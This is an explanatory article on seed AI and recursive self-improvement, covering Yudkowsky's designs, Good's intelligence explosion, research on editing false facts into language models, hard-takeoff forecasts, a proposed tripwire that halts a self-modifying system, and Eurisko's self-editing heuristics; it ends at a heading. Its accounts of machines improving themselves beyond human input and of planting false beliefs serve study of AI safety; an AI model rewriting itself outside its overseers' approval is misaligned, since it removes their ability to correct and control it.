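# Seed AI: machines designed to improve their own code, compared with neural networks and hand-built knowledge systems

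## What a seed AI is, and where a machine's ability is stored

A seed AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that starts with modest ability, can examine and change its own workings, and gets most of its later intelligence from those changes. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term in the late 1990s. The usual definition comes from his essay *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which describes "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement, the most demanding of the three, means that each gain also makes the system better at producing the next one.

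People usually contrast seed AI with two other ways of building a capable machine. One is to write down what the machine should know, statement by statement, as the Cyc project has done since the 1980s. The other is to train a neural network on data, which is how companies build today's language models.

### Origins

The earliest accounts of seed AI were bolder than the 2002 definition. In September 1998 Yudkowsky announced a half-finished online book, *Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998), with "The Art of Seed AIs" among its alternative titles. A year later, in the mailing-list message *Re: AI* (1999), he said he had coined the term. He described a seed AI as one that understands its own source code (the human-readable instructions that define a program) and can rewrite both the code and the architecture. It would redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence gained each time, and stop only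 when it reached the limits of its hardware or was clever enough to invent nanotechnology. His *Plan to Singularity* (1999) set 2010 as the target date for finishing, with 2005 preferable, and named Eurisko as the best existing example. Eurisko was a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb.

By 2002 Yudkowsky had become more cautious. He now wrote that self-improvement yields benefits only once the system has some intelligence to apply, and that human programmers would do nearly all of the improving in the early stages. He called the approach "not a cheap way to achieve AI". Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) reprinted the essay as a chapter of *Artificial General Intelligence*, with the definition unchanged. Popular accounts tend to leave out these cautions. The community wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site where Yudkowsky wrote for years, describes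 a seed AI that starts with minimal intelligence and rewrites its source code "without human intervention", which is close to the view he had abandoned.

The underlying argument goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good considered what would follow from an "ultraintelligent" machine, defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. This conclusion depends on the premise that each machine can design a significantly better successor. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports that the philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out the premise that more intelligence has to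 bring a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation.

Good's machines build successors and don't need to modify their own programs, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets him as describing a feedback process in technology as a whole. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, reissued 2005), Good also predicts that the first ultraintelligent machine will "incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry", which makes it hard to draw a sharp line between self-improving machines and neural networks.

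### One statement in three kinds of machine

Before a machine can improve itself, something in it has to be open to change, and machines differ in where that something is. A small example shows how much. Suppose a system classes whales as mammals, and someone wants it to treat the statement "whales are fish" as true from now on. (Researchers who study such edits like false statements, because a true one might have been in the system all along.)

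In an ordinary program, the ability is in the source code. A program that sorts animals might contain a rule that anything that breathes air and suckles its young is a mammal. To make the program classify whales as fish, a programmer finds that rule and puts an exception above it, which takes a minute if the code is tidy. Other parts of the program may then misbehave. For instance, a part that plans diets for captive animals may stop giving whale calves milk. A program of a million lines can have many such dependencies, but each is in the text, where a programmer can trace it. The code that learns new rules and the code that tests them are also in the text. This appealed to Yudkowsky, who wanted to give an AI a built-in sense for program code, the codic modality.

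A knowledge base is a store of explicit statements in a formal language, from which a separate program draws conclusions. Here the edit replaces one entry, roughly *a whale is a kind of mammal*, with *a whale is a kind of fish*, and anyone who reads the notation can find it. If the store also contains the general statement that fish have gills, the program now concludes that whales have gills, without anyone entering that. Entries that people added separately, such as *whales breathe air*, remain in conflict with the new conclusions until a person or a consistency check finds them. The edit doesn't change the program that draws the conclusions, so improving the reasoning, as opposed to the facts, still requires changing source code.

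Yudkowsky also objected that such entries are readable mostly to people. He argued that a classical AI with a token named "hamburger" knows nothing about hamburgers and can at most recognize a string of letters that programmers typed. If he was right, a machine would need much more than the word "whale" to find its own mistakes about whales.

A neural network has no such entries. It consists of a very large number of simple arithmetic units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. During training, a program called the training code repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A language model is a neural network trained this way to continue text. Llama-2 7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023, has about seven billion weights, none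 of them labeled.

The easiest way to change what a model says about whether whales are mammals is to put a new statement in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. This leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, does change the weights. So do targeted methods such as ROME (rank-one model editing), which find a place in the network tied to the subject and change the numbers there directly.

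Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, ran a test very close to the whale example. They made 976 edits to Llama-2 7B, each moving a thing into a wrong category (a cobra becomes a kind of dog), then asked the model multiple-choice questions about properties that should follow, such as barking. Fine-tuning changed the stated category in 98% of cases and ROME in 78%. But on the properties that should have changed with the category, the model scored only 23% after fine-tuning, no better than guessing, and 43% after ROME. Nineteen people who had to imagine the same changes scored 86%. When the new category was stated in the prompt instead, the model still scored only 47%, so much of the shortfall probably came from its general weakness at drawing consequences rather than from the changes to its weights.

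A larger model and more extensive training give better results. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, worked with Llama 3.3 70B, which has ten times as many weights. AlphaEdit, a leading method for targeted edits, again failed to produce coherent results. Fine-tuning often worked when the model was trained on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the false statement for granted, mixed with as much ordinary web text. A model trained this way to believe that cakes bake at 450°F used that figure when it wrote code for a smart oven, and such models generally kept to their new facts when a second model argued against them. Statements that contradict basic knowledge of the world were less robust. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model applied the law in physics problems but identified it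 as false when told to criticize a text containing it. The claim that whales are fish would presumably be fragile in the same way.

Editing one fact can also change others. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of an athlete's new team, which should change some other facts about the athlete but not their nationality. Where related facts lie close together in the network, even a modest edit can corrupt the ones that should stay the same. Edits can also damage a model's broader abilities. In tests reported in *FisherEdit* (2026), AlphaEdit and another editing method, RECT, lowered a model's scores in coding and science. The paper's new method held those scores steady, and after 1,000 edits the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as after 200, so some of this harm is avoidable.

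Changing a model's weights can also cause harm that standard benchmarks don't detect. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned small models on one false fact each and found their scores on three standard benchmarks unchanged within noise. But the models had become worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a river the researchers had made up. A machine that edited its own weights would have to catch such side effects.

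Training greatly improves a neural network's weights, all at once, without anyone knowing what each number does. But it is hard to make one intended change to the weights and know what it did.

A present-day system also includes more than weights. The training code is ordinary source code, and so is the scaffold, the program around a language model that gives it prompts, tools and memory (some writers call it a harness). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) divides the field into changes to the model and changes to the scaffold. A language model that writes code can therefore work on its own scaffold, or on the training code for a successor, without reading any of its weights. This possibility, which hardly anyone had reason to consider in 2002, makes the contrast between programs and networks much less clear.

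### Learning, self-modification and recursion

Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels of software that changes itself. The first is self-modification. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their own code to escape detection but get no better at anything. Software at the second level does improve, but its procedure for improving stays the same, and he expects diminishing returns from it. The third level, recursive self-improvement, requires that the system also "gets better at getting better".

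Let θ stand for what a system has learned and φ for the procedure that improves it. Ordinary training changes θ at every step but keeps φ fixed, which *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) writes as φₜ₊₁ = φₜ. Recursion requires the system itself to improve φ. The practical test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it makes its next improvement.

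A model that corrects "whales are fish" in its own draft but retains nothing afterwards has made what *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls a local improvement. If it saves a note that whales are mammals, the improvement persists, but the model will make its next improvement in the same way as before. If it rewrites the routine it uses to check its notes, and so catches more errors from then on, it has taken a recursive step. The literature uses "self-improving" loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out that the term covers both a model that fixes its draft and an agent that rewrites its own codebase. Yudkowsky called improvement with a fixed improver weak self-improvement, and improvement with a changing one strong self-improvement.

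Rewriting its own code does not by itself make a program a seed AI. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. The program now runs faster, but it is no better at finding speed-ups than it was before.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) held that no deployed system had convincingly reached strong self-improvement. Much depends on what counts as the "self", a question Salvaggio raised in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) in response to news from that November. The evaluator METR had estimated that benchmark scores at the AI company Anthropic were rising about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for most of the speed-up. If anything improves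 itself in that case, it is the company, including its engineers, models and computers. Good's argument covers such an arrangement, but Yudkowsky's definition does not, because it is about how someone designs a single AI.

### The claim in dispute

The entry on recursive self-improvement in the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, describes seed AIs as systems that gain intelligence mainly through recursive self-improvement. According to the entry, self-improvement would be harder for architectures not designed with that goal, "such as neural networks or large 'hand-coded' projects like Cyc".

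The entry gives almost no argument for this. Its one reason is that nobody designed the other systems for the purpose, which sounds like common sense but doesn't show that such a design would help. LessWrong's entry on seed AI adds that neural networks and other learning methods have not given machines the ability to understand their own programming. That is at least a mechanism, but the entry gives no evidence for it and does not separate the weights from the code around them. "Harder" is also vague. A network might be very good at writing training code for a better network even if it is very bad at reading its own weights. A knowledge base might be easy to correct while the program that reasons over it stays just as limited. The people who built or defended each kind of system do give arguments.

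Yudkowsky holds that a mind with access to its own code, and enough understanding to use that access, can use any gain in intelligence to get better at making the next one. Lenat, who founded Cyc after Eurisko, held that a machine needs a great deal of ordinary knowledge, most of it entered by people, before it can usefully learn or improve on its own. Those who put learning first think that general methods, given enough data and computing power, produce abilities that nobody knows how to write down, and that these may eventually include the ability to build better AI.

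## The case for designing a mind to improve itself

Yudkowsky based his case for seed AI on a comparison between evolution and engineering. Evolution produced human intelligence, the only general intelligence available to study, but it works under limits that engineers don't share. He thought engineers could build a mind free of those limits, and that such a mind could eventually take over some of the engineering.

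### Evolution and the designer

Natural selection spreads a new gene only if the gene helps the animals that carry it now. In Yudkowsky's simplified example, an eye needs five parts (retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve), each part depends on one gene, and 20% of the population carries each gene, independently of the others. The chance that an animal has all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, so a complete eye hardly ever appears for selection to act on. A complex organ has to evolve in steps, each useful by itself once the earlier ones have spread through the species. Selection can hardly ever produce two changes that help together but do harm separately.

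His other example is the genetic code. DNA specifies proteins in three-letter units called codons. There are 64 codons but only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many codons are synonyms. An engineer might assign a spare codon to a new amino acid to widen the range of possible proteins. In evolution this change would be ruinous, because the spare codon already occurs throughout the genome, and every occurrence would have to switch to a synonym at the same moment. Yudkowsky writes that "Evolution never refactors its code", meaning that it never restructures the code as programmers routinely do when they change a convention and update everything that relies on it.

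He thought this history had shaped the human mind. Deliberate thought evolved last, on top of much older systems for seeing, moving and remembering that had developed without it. He reckoned that the 50,000 to 100,000 years since modern humans appeared was too little time for those systems to adjust much. So a person can remember a birthday party but can't observe the hippocampus storing the memory, and can think about thoughts but not about individual neurons. On this view, people can't inspect or rewrite their own minds because of the order in which evolution built them, not because minds in general must have this limit.

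Evolution produced complex systems without general intelligence before it produced complex systems with it. A designer can choose another order. Yudkowsky proposed starting with a full set of crude subsystems that already fit together, which he called a "complete but imbecilic mind". The system would then use what little intelligence it has to improve those subsystems. An AI project would therefore start with a primitive general intelligence and develop it into a complex one.

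Even a primitive version would be complex. He thought the mind needed five levels, each resting on the one below: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He compared the subsystems to the heart, without which an animal doesn't work at all. Awkwardly, most of the proposal's reward therefore comes only after all the parts are in place.

Yudkowsky (2001) described humble beginnings in *Milestones for GISAI*, a mailing-list message. (GISAI was *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, his longer account of the theory.) First the parts would work in isolation. Then they would work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought, which the programmers had planned in advance but which ran on general machinery rather than code written specially for it. Later the programmers would write a concept such as "three billiard balls" by hand, delete it, and put the AI in a small simulated world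 where forming the concept again would be obvious and useful. He guessed that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe at about this point, or somewhat earlier if things went well.

### What the design has to include

Seed AI's most distinctive feature is the codic modality, a built-in sense for program code. Yudkowsky thought that people program badly because they have no such sense. He compared a human programmer to a painter without a visual cortex, who has to place one pixel at a time and work out what the picture must look like so far.

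*What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a message to an online discussion, explains how the sense would work. Someone reading a tic-tac-toe program works out what each line should do and builds up an argument about what the whole program does. Unless the program is very small, the reader soon loses track of the code and reasons from a memory of what it was meant to do. An AI with a codic modality would take in the code and its larger structure together, up to the limits of its working memory. If a line follows a pointer (a reference to a place in memory) without checking that the pointer leads anywhere, the AI would register the missing check much as the eye registers an edge. Yudkowsky suggested that one way to get this effect is to run each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, which gives a rough picture of what the line does in practice.

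A codic modality, or sense for code, would detect features of code and leave the writing to other parts of the mind. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave the general order as represent, notice, understand, invent, and held that each step requires the ones before it. A mind has to notice the regularities in a bicycle before it can understand what the parts are for, and has to understand the parts before it can start from "rapid transportation" and invent a bicycle. For the same reason, he did not count an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, as having a codic modality. It handles some of the same features of code, but no higher-level system forms concepts from them. He excluded Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, for a similar reason: as he understood it, the machine evaluated single positions and could not notice a pattern that recurred across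 the whole search.

In the whale example, an AI with a codic modality that was about to make the animal-sorting program classify whales as fish might immediately notice that the diet planner relies on the same rule. It would then change both together, which is the kind of coordinated edit that evolution can't make.

Yudkowsky expected that an AI with this sense might surpass people at programming before it matched them in general. Language models have since become good at programming before many other skills, which fits that expectation. But they learned it by training on text that includes a lot of code, without anyone first designing a sense for code. One could reply that a network learns to detect features of code during training and so acquires something like a codic modality by itself, in which case the modality matters but doesn't have to be designed by hand.

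A seed AI also needs to observe its own thinking. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary AI called Aisa, which uses heuristics (rules of thumb for what to try next or how to judge a result). His test of whether Aisa has a real model of itself is how tightly the model connects to what it describes, and he distinguishes four degrees:

- **Sensory:** Aisa can register that it is using heuristic X.
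- **Predictive:** Aisa has seen where X tends to come up and how it tends to turn out, so it can predict both.
- **Decisive:** Aisa can use such predictions to choose among a few given options.
- **Manipulative:** Aisa can start from a result and work back to the internal actions that would bring it about, for instance by giving more computing time to a process that yields useful thoughts in a certain kind of situation.

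At the fourth degree, he argues, the sentence "Aisa is using heuristic X" has a meaning that a mere database label lacks. This does not settle whether Aisa can properly say "I". If Aisa predicts that a similar AI, Aileen, will use heuristic X, it is forecasting something outside its control, but when Aisa plans to use X itself, its statement that it will do so helps bring that about. The difference matters for any plan with several steps, because the first step is worth taking only if the planner can count on itself to take the others.

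People can observe a little of their own thinking, but there is much they can't observe, including how attention moves, why one thought follows another, and how practice strengthens a skill. A machine that could observe these processes would have a much better idea of which ones to improve.

The design should also let deliberate thought work inside processes that are automatic in people. People can reason about how vision works, but they can't use reasoning to do part of the visual system's job. An AI could be built to do this. Suppose an automatic routine forms concepts by grouping animals with similar shapes, and so puts whales with fish. If the AI can use deliberate reasoning within the routine, it can decide that lungs and milk matter more than fins. Yudkowsky thought it unhealthy for human programmers to tune an AI's concepts permanently, but acceptable for the AI to do so through its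 own deliberation.

An AI could also benefit from moving work in the other direction, by handing routine reasoning to a simplified process that runs faster, or by writing an ordinary program and using the output in its own thinking. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov writing search programs that contributed directly to his intuitive view of the board.

The last feature is the ability to use added hardware. By Yudkowsky's figures, the part of the brain behind the forehead grew about sixfold, relative to what is expected for a primate, over the five million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a sixfold increase takes 3.9 years, and a project with a striking result might get funding for a cluster hundreds of times larger much sooner. He granted that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware. But people can add brainpower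 only by adding people, and he doubted that this is a good substitute for a bigger mind. In his view, six people have a fair advantage over one, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

### How skill at programming feeds back

These features matter because they make a loop possible. In Yudkowsky's account, the subsystems of a mind give rise to general talents, such as spotting an analogy, and talents combine with experience to produce skill in particular fields. In people the sequence mostly ends there, because even a brilliant programmer can't edit their own neurons. A seed AI's subsystems are programs, and programming is one of its fields, so it can use its programming skill to change the subsystems that the skill came from.

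Each time the AI improves one of its own components, it becomes partly the cause of that component. He called this self-encapsulation. Suppose the AI has rewritten the routine that finds relevant memories, and a month later its programmers improve its ability to spot analogies. The AI might then return to the routine and find a better version that it missed the first time. The programmers' improvement has then led to a second one that they didn't work on, though it may not lead to a third. If the AI has taken over only a few small components, he expected these secondary effects to be small compared with what the programmers do directly.

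The clearest version of the idea comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. It appears in the post "Recursive Self-Improvement", collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In the example, someone first asks a capable AI to write a chess program. The AI writes it using its existing thinking processes and what it knows about chess and programming, and is itself unchanged afterward.

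Suppose someone then asks the AI for a better algorithm than X, which its own memory uses to store, associate and retrieve memories. The AI approaches this like any other programming job. If it finds a better algorithm, it can install it and remember better whatever it works on afterward, including the next version of the memory algorithm. A human programmer who solved the same problem would have a useful product but no better memory.

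The example depends on the memory algorithm being a separate piece of code that the AI can find, understand and replace. A neural network has no such piece for most of what it knows, because what it has learned is spread over its weights. A language model could still propose a better design for a network's memory, but somebody would probably have to train a new network to get the full benefit. That would make each round of improvement slower and more expensive, but it wouldn't rule out the loop.

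Yudkowsky divided any self-improving process into an improver and a content base, the store of things the improver works on. The memory example is strong self-improvement, because improving the content also makes the improver more intelligent. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays constant. His examples are evolution, which acts on genes, and human culture, in which roughly constant brains have accumulated knowledge. Weak self-improvement can still be fast. He said that culture grows exponentially, because knowledge makes it easier to get more knowledge.

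Yudkowsky concluded that strong self-improvement would not necessarily outpace the weak kind from the start. Human culture had a powerful improver from the beginning, but a seed AI starts with a very weak one. The history of culture therefore gives no reason to expect a seed AI's early growth to be as fast as exponential, or its later growth to be limited to exponential.

Hanson thought history already contained a fair test of self-improvement. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team produced a working hypertext system and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and much else. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands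 of small insights, which usually come from a large community, and asked why a small team of AI minds should be any different.

Yudkowsky replied that the cases differ in "recursivity", meaning how fast a competitor's output becomes part of its own resources or structure. A better text editor helps an engineer somewhat, but the engineer still thinks with the same brain. Recursivity is what makes the memory example special, but the point about small insights still stands, because a better memory algorithm may also need thousands of them.

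### Stages of self-understanding

Yudkowsky did not think of self-understanding as something a machine either has or lacks. He described four stages, which he called epochs:

1. The AI can change code without changing the algorithm. This is what an optimizing compiler does. For example, it finds a calculation that gives the same answer on every pass through a loop, and moves it outside the loop so that the program does it once. He did not count this as understanding in any real sense.
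2. The AI can change algorithms in line with simple beliefs about what they are for. A stack, for instance, is a store from which the last item in comes out first. A programmer can build one as an array, with the items side by side, or as a linked list, with each item pointing to the next. An AI at this stage knows what the two have in common and can replace one with the other. In 2002 he considered this out of range for any AI working it out by itself. A present-day language model explains it without trouble.
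3. The AI can connect simple measures of its own thinking to particular algorithms. It might measure how quickly a concept comes up and how often the concept turns out to be useful, trace a poor score to the retrieval routine, and then invent and test another routine.
4. The AI understands intelligence as the product of the whole system, and can follow the connection from that idea, through its observations of its own thinking, down to source code and stored data. It can then invent a new cognitive process and fit it in. For instance, it might add a process that looks for an assumption shared by several failed plans and raises a warning when the assumption appears again.

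An AI at the third stage can invent algorithms, but they may all be worse than the ones its programmers wrote. Because the stages don't measure quality, Yudkowsky separately described how far the improvements lead. At the lowest level, the AI applies a fixed set of routines everywhere and then stops improving. At the next level, it searches for improvements, but each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, and it can find only limited kinds of gain. Higher up, it always sees more possible improvements than it has time to make, but only its programmers can make it intelligent enough to see new kinds. At the highest level, some of its own improvements also make it intelligent enough to see new kinds.

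The next stage is what he called open-ended self-improvement, in which progress would continue without human programmers. By the time the AI had made all the improvements it could see at one level of intelligence, it would be intelligent enough to see more. He compared this to a ladder on which each rung has to give enough of a view to reach the next, so the outcome depends on how far apart the rungs are. In 2002 he wrote that nobody had any idea where the open-ended stage begins or how fast progress would be from there. He later tried to describe the effect of this spacing with growth equations.

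His main argument for expecting a machine to get that far was conditional. If people build an AI and program improvements to it until it reaches roughly human ability, then improving that AI is a task people have done, and an AI with human ability should be able to learn it. He thought denying this would be biological chauvinism. He added that the AI needn't reach full human ability first, since compilers already do better than people at some low-level work simply because they are fast and don't get bored.

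This is a strong argument, but it supports only part of the case for seed AI, because it applies to any machine of human ability whose makers improve it by doing intellectual work. A neural network that can write training code fits this description as well as a mind with a codic modality does. To show that a seed AI would have an advantage over such a network, one must also show that its architecture, with a designed sense for code, a view of its own heuristics and replaceable subsystems, makes the self-improvement loop faster or lets it start earlier. Yudkowsky made these claims plausible, but he had no working system on which to test them.

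### Why he thought networks and semantic nets were poor material

A semantic net is a knowledge base made of labeled points joined by labeled links. For example, a link meaning "is a kind of" might join "whale" to "mammal". Yudkowsky called semantic nets "poisonous to AI research" and thought their links were as oversimplified as their points. He criticized Cyc for the same reason.

He also thought that semantic nets, neural networks, search trees and genetic algorithms were popular because they all work by themselves. Someone can add a semantic net to a project without designing a system for forming memories or a sense that supplies mental images. Hardly anyone reused Eurisko's self-modifying heuristics, which he admired, and he guessed that this was because they were too complicated to rebuild in an afternoon. He thought researchers never built a complete mind because they kept choosing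 tools that didn't need one around them.

He attributed this to what he called physics envy, the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence as a few equations explain motion. Early enthusiasts for neural networks liked to say that the networks used the same parallel architecture as the human brain. He answered that they could at most have claimed the architecture of an earthworm's brain, and that even this would have been wrong because real neurons are so complicated.

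Yudkowsky's main objection to neural networks was that "genericity is not the same as generality." A method is generic if one can apply it to many different problems, one at a time. A neural network is generic because it can learn to solve any problem where a series of small improvements leads to a solution, provided the path is easy enough for the available computing power. A mind is general if it can handle unfamiliar problems by modeling them, predicting what will happen and working back from its goals. He thought this required many specialized subsystems working together, and that no amount of a generic method would replace them.

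The comparison with evolution suggests a related worry about training. Unlike a mutation, each adjustment in training is chosen to reduce the error, but it still follows the local slope. Training lacks a way to make the kind of rearrangement a designer can plan, one that makes things worse now and much better after twenty more changes.

The proviso about computing power proved important. In 2002, computers were too weak for the generic method to solve most interesting problems. As computing power grew, the same method solved more of them, and single networks trained on text now handle a range of subjects that Yudkowsky expected only a system with many designed parts to handle. Even if such a network develops specialized parts during training, as he might argue, a generic method has produced them, which he doubted it could do.

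These passages also contain surprisingly little about whether a machine can read its own weights, which now seems to be the main difference between seed AI and networks. They object mainly that a network leaves out most of a mind. *Creating Friendly AI* does mention opacity, in a table of assumptions for people who want an advanced AI to stay benevolent. The table lists "self-opaque neural nets" among the assumptions that would be unsafe to rely on, next to the assumption that an AI lacks the skill to rewrite its own goals. So Yudkowsky did connect opacity with difficulty in self-modification, but he didn't want anyone's safety to depend on that difficulty lasting.

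### His own limits, and the forecast of 2001

Yudkowsky was cautious in his 2002 essay because the plan was circular. The AI has to be intelligent before it can help make itself intelligent, and the less intelligent it is, the smaller the parts of itself it can understand. He therefore expected a young seed AI to work on small components, using simple measures of success from its programmers. It would be useful at that stage because it could spend hours on adjustments that bore people.

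The programmers' share of the work would shrink only slowly. At first the AI and its programmers together would get no more done than programmers with an ordinary compiler. Then the AI would improve a handful of components, which would show progress but wouldn't noticeably speed up the work. Later it might take over much of the labor, while people still supplied almost all the creative steps. It would make the same kinds of improvement as its programmers only after that, and even then they would be better at it or have more time. He also conceded that his essay describes the parts of a mind without explaining how to build them.

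In his 2001 milestones, Yudkowsky expected the first stage to involve only unintelligent self-modification, with heuristics improving other heuristics in the background, as in Eurisko. In the second stage, the AI would use general intelligence to understand and change its own design, and would eventually rewrite itself in machine code. The third stage would bring its skills up to human level and perhaps add hardware. He used the term "hard takeoff" only for a rise in intelligence that needs no significant further human input and continues until the AI is well past human intelligence, so an AI that only edits its own code hasn't begun one. His best guess was that a hard takeoff would begin once the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence but before it equaled people.

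In *Creating Friendly AI*, published in June 2001, Yudkowsky considered an "ultrarapid takeoff" the most likely scenario. (By Friendly AI he meant AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them.) His default picture was of one seed AI that becomes superintelligent and then develops technologies such as nanotechnology as fast as physically possible. He expected the moment of takeoff to depend on how much computing power the system had and how good it was at rewriting its own source code. Delay would therefore make matters worse, because the longer the research took, the more computing power would be available, so a takeoff would start from a lower level of intelligence and go faster.

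He took this seriously enough to design a safeguard, a program that would count every improvement the system made to itself. If 1,000 improvements were normal for a day, then 50,000 without a programmer's approval would make the system stop improving and call for help, and 51,000 would make it save its state and shut down. The count had to be checked after every improvement, because a fast machine might improve itself a great deal in an hour. He recommended such a feature for any recursively self-improving system, however primitive.

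The forecast has not come true. His earlier target date for finishing a seed AI, 2010 at the latest, passed without one. The Singularity Institute, the nonprofit he worked for, had the stated goal of building a seed AI, but it never produced one, even after it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An old entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki states that no seed AI is known to exist. No other kind of AI has gone through a hard takeoff either. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) still held that recursive improvement could lead to an explosive transition, particularly if systems came to improve themselves without human help over a wide range of abilities.

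Another prediction in *Creating Friendly AI* has held up better. Yudkowsky argued that the more computing power there is, the less insight anyone needs to create an AI. With enough computing power, he wrote, methods such as directed evolution, in which a program generates variants and keeps the best, would do as well as intelligent design or better. He saw this as a danger, because people could then build minds they didn't understand. Training a neural network is a different kind of search, but it also substitutes computing power for insight, and it produced capable machines before anyone managed to design a seed AI.

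## Three systems meant to modify themselves: Eurisko, the Gödel machine and AERA

Some researchers have built, or specified in mathematical detail, machines meant to change their own workings. Lenat wrote Eurisko at Stanford between 1976 and the early 1980s. Jürgen Schmidhuber published the mathematical design for the Gödel machine in 2003. About ten years later, a group led from Reykjavik built AERA, which learned to take part in a simple spoken interview.

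All three systems store their abilities in a form they can read, so none of them has to interpret unlabeled weights. They differ in what they may change, what proposes a change, and how they judge it. To decide whether to keep a change, Eurisko used scores, the Gödel machine requires a mathematical proof, and AERA checks predictions against what happens.

### AM, the program Eurisko was meant to fix

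Eurisko grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), the program Lenat wrote for his doctorate in 1976. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and 243 heuristics for exploring them. One heuristic was to look for examples of a concept, and another was to try a more general version of any concept that had few examples. AM kept a list of possible tasks, worked on the one with the highest rating, and stored what it found as new concepts.

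*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how AM got from sets to prime numbers. The union of sets led to addition, and addition to multiplication. A heuristic for studying the inverses of interesting functions then led from multiplication to divisors, and one that looked for extreme cases led to the numbers with only two divisors, the primes. AM went on to propose a version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

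After AM had made about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. It began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat blamed the heuristics, because he had written them for sets and the program was now working on numbers. When he added some new ones by hand, the share of good concepts rose slightly. He wanted a program that could come up with new heuristics without him.

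### What Eurisko could change

Eurisko stored all its knowledge in records, each divided into named slots. The record for an energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had slots for the weapon categories it belonged to, who created the record, and when. Another slot, which Lenat called Worth, held a rating from 0 to 1,000 of how useful such guns are.

A heuristic was a record too, with slots for its conditions, its actions and its past performance. Heuristics worked by examining and changing records, so in principle it was simple for a heuristic to modify other heuristics or itself. Records also represented the kinds of slot and the main loop that chose what to work on next.

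In practice Eurisko could safely change much less than this. In his main paper on the program, *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat reports that he wanted a record for every function in the code but had written records for only about half. He had made the main loop editable so that the program could improve it, but this "has always resulted in bugs", which he blamed partly on the program's poor grasp of programming.

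Even changing heuristics didn't work at first. In the early versions, each heuristic had only two important slots, IF and THEN, and each slot held a lot of code, often more than a page. A small change to a page of code nearly always breaks it. Over six years Lenat, and later Eurisko itself, divided the two slots into dozens of narrower ones. For instance, many heuristics ended by printing a message, so Lenat created a slot just for final messages. The average length of the code in a slot fell from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce sensible new heuristics.

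The narrow slots served part of the purpose that Yudkowsky later intended for a codic modality. Eurisko had no way to determine what a piece of code was for, but the slot's name indicated roughly what to expect there, including how long the code should take to run. Unlike a codic modality, the slots required someone to divide up the code first. Without that help, Eurisko mostly failed when it tried to change code that was still in large blocks.

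### One modification from start to finish

Lenat describes what happened to a heuristic called H12, which had been used many times with success.

1. A general heuristic recommended trying to generalize any operator with a good record. Heuristics count as operators, so Eurisko put "generalize H12" on its list of tasks.
2. When the task came up, another heuristic noticed that H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant, and that this test joined several conditions with AND. It made a copy, H12′, with OR in place of AND.
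3. Eurisko tried out H12′ and kept records. The copy passed the quick test much more often, as one would expect. But it passed the stricter test that followed no more often than H12 did, and the quick test was no faster. So the change only wasted time.
4. Eurisko deleted H12′.
5. It then wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a condition of a heuristic. Another was never to generalize the quick test, and a third was never to change the main connective in any slot.
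6. Most of these were likely to be too sweeping, so Eurisko gave each only some chance of being followed and tracked the results. It eventually kept the first and a variant of the second.

This is a small case of what Yudkowsky would call strong self-improvement, since the new heuristics changed how Eurisko made later changes to itself. It is also a fair indication of the scale of Eurisko's self-improvement, because after much work the program had learned to avoid one kind of bad edit.

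### The heuristic that took credit for other discoveries

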